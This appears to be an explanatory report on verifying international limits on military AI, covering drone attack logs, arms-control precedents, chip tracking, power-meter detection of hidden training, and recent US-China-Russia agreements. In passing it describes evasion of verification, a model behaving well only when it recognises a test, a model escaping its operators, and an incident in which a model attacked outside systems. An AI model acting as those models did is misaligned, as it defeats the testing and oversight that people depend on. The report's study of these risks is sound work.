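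An international organisation collects the hashes during regular inspections but leaves the records with the army. Months later, when the details no longer affect the fighting, it asks for the records of some attacks, chosen at random or because they looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again, and if they match the ones it collected, nobody has altered the records since the attack. If the drone's box shows a launch with no earlier command from a console, the drone may have fired by itself. If 20 of 1,000 logged attacks lacked a human command, a random check of 100 would include at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time.

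The technology is cheap because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and hashing software is common. But the hash proves only that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, and the record could have been false from the start. An army could let software choose the targets and hash a video of an officer who appears to choose them. Such a video is much easier to fake now than in 2013.

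Even an accurate record may show an officer who approves everything. The scheme could still be useful then, because investigators would see what the officer saw and for how long. They could tell a two-second approval from a considered one, which they cannot do from any government's current statements.

Drones that destroy themselves when they attack are a harder problem because the glass box is destroyed too. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the console just before the attack. Jamming could prevent this, so an investigator who found a gap in the records might not be able to tell cheating from a lost signal.

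An army could also use drones that it never registered and that have no glass box. Altmann suggests looking for indirect signs, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control. The scheme doesn't prevent an army from preparing autonomous software and saving it for a major war, when its leaders may not care what an investigation finds a year later. In 2024 Altmann wrote that the glass boxes still had to be built and tested, and that ways to cheat still needed a systematic study.

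### What earlier treaties could check

Many arms control agreements have no verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect some unverified rules, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But a state that expects autonomous drones to win battles has more reason to break limits on them.

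Nuclear weapons have the strongest record of verification, partly because nuclear material emits radiation that instruments can detect. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Experts developed equipment that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement that would show whether an AI model will do harm.

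The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre. It has been less successful at finding sites that states conceal. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb at undeclared sites while the agency inspected the declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agency has often learned of violations from national governments.

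Chemical weapons resemble AI more closely, because many of their ingredients also have civilian uses. International inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed the stockpile it declared, as they did for Russia in 2017. The next year, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. If Britain was right, Russia had kept a capability that the inspectors never saw.

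The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of the convention until defectors revealed the programme. Insiders may be just as important for a treaty on AI, because a data centre can train a military model on ordinary chips, much as a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in ordinary equipment.

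The Alva Myrdal Centre also studied whether states verify more strictly when a weapon is more dangerous, and found that this is only partly true. It concluded that how much access inspectors get and what triggers an inspection matter most. Negotiators on AI would therefore have to agree on these terms as well as the number of visits.

### What random inspections can find

Suppose a country declares 100 AI data centres, two of which are breaking an agreement, and inspectors visit 30 at random. The chance that they miss the first offending site is 70 in 100. If they miss it, the chance that they also miss the second is 69 in 99. The chance that they miss both is therefore about 49 per cent, and the chance that they visit at least one is about 51 per cent.

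| Declared sites inspected, out of 100 | Chance of visiting an offender if one declared site is in breach | If two declared sites are in breach | If the breach is at an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 51% | 0% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| 70 | 70% | 91% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Inspectors can also miss a breach at a site they visit. If they recognise one only 80 per cent of the time, the 51 per cent chance of detection falls to 42 per cent. Repeated inspections improve the odds. Three separate rounds of 30 visits would reach at least one of the two sites 88 per cent of the time if the breaches continued. A government worried about those odds would move the forbidden work to an undeclared site, which inspectors would never find even if they visited all 100 declared sites every week.

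### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose starting with locating AI chips, and prefer tracking the chips to searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to show whether any are removed. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

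A chip could also report its location by answering messages from servers in known places, because the delay limits how far away it could be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this method as new but possible with existing technology, and as less invasive than a visit. It may be good enough to catch smugglers. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that the cheater is a government, worry that it could extract the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity, then have another machine answer from the expected place.

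New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A government would find it very hard to build a secret factory for such chips.

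Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which used public records and satellite images to look only for large facilities, and identified sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. An intelligence agency could probably do better, but even a small share of these chips would be enough for a secret project.

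Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, might train a large model together. Ten such sites would have 50,000 chips, and satellites might miss all ten sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI needs fewer chips, finding hidden sites is the first part of an agreement to fail.

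### Secret training and substituted models

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre's operator declares what each chip did, and verifiers repeat random parts of the work on secure computers to see whether they get the same results. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verifiers can account for 7 million of them, at most 200,000 are left for secret work. At that rate, a forbidden training run that needed 4 million chip-hours would take 20 months at one such centre, but only two months at ten centres working together.

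Another method would slow the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors could let the chips in a group of 128 exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. Each group could still run a finished model that answers questions in text, but training a large model across many groups would become very inefficient. The method needs only minor changes to existing equipment and doesn't reveal the operator's code. A cheating state would look for ways to train a model with less communication between chips, and researchers are already developing such techniques for commercial reasons.

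A treaty might also require safety tests before anyone uses a powerful model. The verifier would have to know that the tested model was the one in use, not a better-behaved substitute. Some chips have a protected area that can run an agreed test without showing the model to the tester or the test questions to the model's owner. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Even a perfectly secure test would reveal little about a model that behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested.

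### Six ways to catch a violation

Baker and colleagues break verification of large-scale AI into four checks: whether operators have described their work truthfully, whether that work follows the rules, whether declared data centres are doing anything else, and whether hidden data centres exist. A cheating state will target the weakest check. The table lists six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues think could each eventually cover all four.

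| Layer | What it could reveal | What it needs, and how ready it is | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and models that a chip used | Chips that resist tampering; present versions are probably too easy to hack | Attack the chip, or have its maker add a back door |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | Devices that both sides trust; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Encrypt the data or hide messages in it |
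| Physical sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the operator declared | Sensors, and secure computers to repeat declared work; still at the research stage | Disguise secret work as declared work |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Protection and regular contact with inspectors; little preparation | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Access to staff; little preparation | Choose and coach the people who answer |
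| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking; already in use | Counter-intelligence |

Security features inside the chips would show most clearly what the chips did, but such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If inspectors found a flaw in chips already in use, fixing it could be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip meters of computing, proofs of training and hardware off-switches among the tools that a treaty would most need but that are still in research and development.

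One advantage of taps is that engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Like the glass box, it would store hashes and leave the data with the owner, who would have to produce items on request. If the owner had misreported one item in 1,000, a random check of 3,200 items would reveal it 96 per cent of the time, however much data had passed through.

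Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, but it would not stop the work itself. It is better suited to training than to military planning, because a stolen or secretly trained model is an enormous file, while a list of targets could fit in a short message or on a piece of paper.

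The verification layers that depend on people could start soonest. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. A military project might involve fewer people, and they would risk prison for talking to a foreign inspector. The number of witnesses will also shrink as AI does more of the research. Even so, a state that wanted to defeat the technical layers would need people to tamper with chips or build a hidden site, and any of them could reveal what it was doing.

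### Power meters under test

Research in autumn 2026 tested how much a verifier could learn from electricity use. A power meter is useful because the verifier can own it and attach it outside the operator's computers. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, typically about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for that rhythm in simulated readings from a whole data centre. When the operator didn't try to hide it, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs.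 In small-scale training, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. These figures are promising, but they don't come from a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

It is harder to determine how much secret computing a power meter can rule out. The same three researchers studied this on Nvidia's A100 chips for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In one common number format, a single arithmetic operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A cheat could claim to be running the operations that use the most energy, run those that use the least, and use the difference for secret operations that need as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Each declared operation would then leave enough energy for about two hidden ones.

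In a demonstration, a chip used about 22 per cent of its capacity for declared work and ran hidden operations equal to 41 per cent of its capacity, while its total energy use looked consistent with what had been declared. If that carried over to a data centre with 10,000 chips, the operator could hide the equivalent of about 3 million chip-hours a month. In theory, an energy meter alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the declared capacity, because some operations run twice as fast as the declared ones. That worst case overstates how much useful work an operator could hide, since the hidden operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros and computed nothing useful.

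The most work that could be hidden falls to about 6 per cent of capacity if the verifier can repeat the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed. This figure also assumes that the secret work resembles the real AI calculations that Kimpson and colleagues measured. But they know of no ready-to-use method for a verifier to learn the clock speed. They also tested only single chips of one model, and read the energy from the chips' own counters instead of an outside meter.

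*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a current probe clamped to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip. The verifier first records the current while the chip does permitted work, then looks for anything different. In one day's test, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a large data centre would need a stricter rule for raising an alarm.

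The method depends on a first recording that contains only permitted work. The verifier used about 28 minutes of such work to set how unusual a signal had to be to raise an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to that recording, the method missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson used a very small AI model and didn't test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to avoid detection.

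Such results support Scher and Thiergart's view that most technical methods need years of development. They also think physical access can often replace missing technology, because inspectors living at a data centre could watch the equipment and shut it down if they couldn't establish what it was doing. Governments may accept such inspectors at a commercial data centre before they accept them at one used to plan wars.

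### Weapons that run on small chips

Counting AI chips would do little to restrain drones. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A treaty might cover any training run that used 2,000 chips for 90 days, or about 4.3 million chip-hours. An army that trained a target-recognition model on eight chips for a week would use 1,344 chip-hours, less than a three-thousandth of that amount.

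Running the recogniser takes even less. Ukraine reported finding an Nvidia module in Russia's V2U drone, and the cheapest version of that module uses at most about 25 watts. Satellites can begin to detect a data centre at 10 megawatts, which could power 400,000 of these modules. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. A treaty covering them would have to track parts used in robots, cameras and games consoles.

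Limits on computing would affect the large models that plan operations, analyse intelligence or carry out cyberattacks, and above all any attempt to build superintelligence. The limits would mostly slow the arrival of new models, because an army could keep using the ones it had. Running a finished model at a headquarters takes far fewer chips than training it, and Baker and colleagues mostly do not try to verify such small-scale use. They also expect any fixed limit to become easier to evade each year as chips and methods improve. In their view, limits could delay the spread of new abilities, leaving time to understand them and prepare defences, but could not prevent it permanently.

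The best evidence about a cheap autonomous drone may come from its wreckage. Without an inspection or the owner's permission, investigators who recover an intact memory chip could learn whether the software was able to choose a target. But they would learn this only after the drone had flown, and its owner could program the next one to erase its memory.

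## Have the three governments accepted any limits?

The United States, China and Russia all accept the laws of war, which apply to every weapon, but none has accepted a legally binding limit written specifically for military AI. They have accepted some voluntary texts, most of them short, and Russia has accepted the fewest.

| Text | United States | China | Russia | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
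| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | People stay responsible for the use of weapons |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Led it, then suspended its efforts | Did not join | Did not join | Testing, training and a way to switch systems off |
| Joint statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Accepted | Accepted | Not involved | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
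| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Not invited | Human responsibility, oversight and testing |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | Not involved | Talks, and a way to communicate about AI incidents |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Two more years of drafting |

### What existing law requires

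The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and to call off an attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. China and Russia have also joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check that each new weapon is lawful. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own rules require a similar review. No state has to publish the results, so these reviews give rivals little reassurance.

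States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties, which include all three powers, decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. One is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles don't specify when a person has to decide. An officer who launched 500 autonomous drones would be responsible for all of them, and could satisfy the principle on responsibility without seeing any of the targets.

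### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in a statement quoted by Lonergan. This wording would allow China to use software to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as Xi gave the order. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader joint pledge in 2022 to keep people involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision.

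Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made statements of this kind, if looser ones by other governments are included. Russia still appears to have made none that mentions AI.

The governments gave up little by making these promises, because their leaders already want to keep the final decision for themselves. The promises could still be useful if an adviser one day proposed an automatic launch system, since opponents could point to a public commitment against it.

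The United States is less willing to let other countries hold it to the same standard. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution calling on nuclear-armed states to make sure that people, not machines, have ultimate control over nuclear use. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia both opposed it, although the United States had already promised much the same thing.

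### Declarations with fewer great powers

American officials drafted the most detailed set of voluntary rules, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that join it agree to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems throughout their service life, and to train operators to recognise automation bias. States should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had joined by late 2024, and each judges its own compliance. An early draft contained the nuclear promise, but the final version left it out. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration.

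The United States and China have become less willing to endorse the documents produced at a separate series of summits on military AI, which the Netherlands started. At The Hague in 2023, both endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed a longer "blueprint" and China didn't. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither signed the summit's document. Only 35 of the 85 countries present did, among them Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists Russia among the countries that refused, but according to Just Security, the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia's complaints about its exclusion support Just Security's account.

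The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. This explains why a state might avoid a binding limit that its enemy could ignore. It explains less well why a state would refuse to sign the A Coruña principles, which were voluntary, so a signatory could have kept building the same weapons. Governments may have feared that campaigners, courts or allies would later treat the principles as obligations.

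The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The second resolution passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also opposed. It mainly asked states to discuss the subject for three days, but the American delegation saw it as a first step towards a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

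China voted for the resolution and attended the talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not go. Russia took part and said it could accept a permanent forum if every decision required consensus and all the big powers participated. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which had not met formally that year because the United States objected. Just Security calls this proposal perhaps mischievous. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), proposals at the meeting ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The participants agreed on none of them.

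### The Geneva mandate of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them and hoped to finish within a year. On 21 November the conference agreed instead that a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, as Jurist explains. That decision also needs consensus, so any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

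The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The diplomat's judgment seems more accurate. The experts have a deadline and a text to produce, which is more than years of discussion had achieved, but no government has to change what it does in the meantime.

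American delegates preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence needs. It also raised procedural objections that forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was filibustering, while the Americans sought wording everyone could accept. The diplomats were anonymous and the account includes no Russian reply, but it fits what a Russian diplomat told a UN meeting in 2023. He said many delegations put human control first, but "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different".

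The states that want a treaty reply that the laws of war were written for human decisions. If an autonomous drone hits an ambulance, investigators can already ask whether the commander took feasible precautions, but the law doesn't specify how much the commander had to know about the drone's software, or how long the drone may search for targets without supervision. A treaty could limit the targets, area and duration of each attack, which would make it easier to tell who had broken a rule. Russia describes such limits as forms of human control, so it seems to object less to the limits than to anyone else enforcing them.

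Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, so that no single state could veto a treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, says such treaties can take 15 months. She dismissed an American proposal to spend five years settling a mandate. States used this route to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. The bans still led many other countries to destroy their stocks. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the three powers could lose members for the same reason.

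### How little China would ban

Of the three governments, China publicly sounds closest to the treaty's supporters. It says it favours a binding instrument, and in November it was among the states willing to consider a new protocol. But its 2018 and 2022 papers to the Geneva talks define the weapons it would ban by five characteristics, and the wording implies that a weapon must have all five. The table applies this definition to the Phalanx gun, a drone that hunts air-defence radars beyond radio range, and Russia's V2U as Ukrainian intelligence describes it.

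| China's characteristic | Phalanx in automatic mode | Radar-hunting drone | V2U under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | No, a sailor watches | Yes, after launch | Apparently |
| Impossible to stop once started | No | Yes, until its fuel runs out | Apparently |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No, it seeks only radars | Not known |
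| Learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No | No | No evidence of this |

None of the three weapons clearly falls under the ban, and few commanders would want one that did. In 2022 China also described a class of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people can suspend at any time. An army could make almost any drone "acceptable" by adding a stop command, even if jamming would probably block it.

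China may have meant the definition as a starting point that everyone could accept, and a broader one could have outlawed defensive guns that many navies rely on. But under this definition, China could sign its proposed treaty without giving up any weapon it is known to have. Just Security expects China to be cautious about rules that would limit its military advantages.

### The American-Chinese incident channel

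On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Within a week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. China's official announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), closely matches the American summary, except that the Americans call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

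Two days before the New York meeting, CNN revealed that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false AI-written report. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, treats the near miss as the reason for the channel. The timing makes this plausible, but neither government has linked the two.

Nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. An account linked to Chinese state television listed the open questions in an October post, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The questions include which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report it, what information it must share, and what happens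 if it doesn't.

It is also unclear who would answer an alert. Bessent leads for the United States, while China has named nobody, according to Huxiu. A finance ministry could handle a rogue trading program, but if a naval drone had just fired on a ship, naval officers would be the ones who knew what had happened and could stop the other drones. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

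The dialogue was supposed to meet again in November, and Bessent had said it would do so in Shenzhen, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails", but did not define superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session.

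Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had also agreed on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives three versions of the agreement. In the first, people should be involved in every military decision that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and in the third, no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first could rule out a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, depending on what "involved" means. The third would allow a president to order an invasion and leave every later choice of target to machines. Neither government seems to have published an agreed text, and Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither has explained how the agreement would work.

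### What still includes Russia

No agreement between Russia and either of the other two powers is specifically about military AI. Some older agreements between Russia and the United States could help if AI caused an accident. Under a 1971 agreement that has no end date, each must notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. If an American AI agent accidentally interfered with a Russian warning radar, Russia would have to tell the United States, which might not know what its agent had done.

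The New START treaty, which expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, was the last limit on the size of American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It also gave each the right to 18 inspections a year and regular data on the other's forces. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. When the treaty expired, the two countries also lost the framework for resuming inspections.

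New START had no rules on AI, but its loss could make AI more dangerous. A modern version of VRYAN, the Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American attack, would have less confirmed information, and officers would have fewer independent facts to check it against. China was never a party to the treaty, so it and the United States have no such framework to rebuild.

### The Cold War hotline

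Lonergan suggests judging the American-Chinese channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other. It doesn't restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power, and nobody can enforce it. The United States and the Soviet Union took several such steps, which provide some evidence on whether they work between enemies.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in translation. The next year the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline between their capitals, using teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than telephone calls. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty by mistake, and American aircraft took off from a carrier in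 response. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention in the war.

A similar message could help after a clash between autonomous drones, while leaders were deciding whether to send more forces. Getting them to believe it would be harder than sending it, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also blame its software. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to tell President Carter that the Afghan government had invited them, which Carter knew to be false. An apology for a drone's mistake would be more convincing if the sender also accepted a military disadvantage, such as grounding every other drone of that type.

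The hotline also depended on the sender knowing what had happened. Johnson's officers knew why they had launched their aircraft. But Anthropic didn't discover until August 2026 that one of its models had attacked outside systems in January, so no official could have sent a warning in time.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other by sailing across each other's bows and pointing guns. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. In 1972 the two navies agreed to keep their distance, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from both sides met every year to go through complaints.

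Harassment continued, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a political dispute over the right to sail there, which rules on seamanship couldn't settle. But John Lehman, the US Navy secretary and a critic of arms control, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Other changes may have helped, so the decline can't all be credited to the agreement. The annual meetings also continued through years when relations were otherwise terrible.

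The agreement had advantages that a promise about AI would lack. A captain can see where another ship's guns are pointing, but not whether its software needs permission to fire. Both navies also wanted to protect their crews, whereas a navy that loses an uncrewed boat loses only money. But rules for drones could follow the same model if they covered what drones do rather than how their software makes decisions. CNAS suggested such an agreement in 2021. Two navies could agree that an uncrewed boat must stay a kilometre from the other side's ships, show a particular light when operating on its own, and never aim at a ship that is leaving. Each navy could use ordinary cameras and radar to check that the other was following the rules.

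### Would Beijing pick up the telephone?

Sceptics can point out that the United States and China have a worse record of talking to each other in a crisis than the Cold War rivals had, even though the telephones worked. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official by telephone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

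China has had reasons to be wary of crisis rules. Its officials have compared them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, since the rules would make it safer for the American military to patrol close to China. Agreeing to talk can also look like accepting the other side's right to be there. That objection is weaker for AI, because either country could want a warning that a model has escaped its operators' control without approving of the other's patrols.

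Some sceptics worry that a weak agreement can be worse than none, since leaders may take more risks if they think they can rely on a hotline in a crisis, or may stop pressing for stronger rules. The second danger seems more real. At the Geneva conference, the United States mentioned the Trump-Xi discussions on human control while resisting a binding treaty. But without American and Chinese agreement, the most likely alternative in November 2026 was no limit at all, and a channel with named officers, an agreed list of incidents and regular test messages would require very little of either country.
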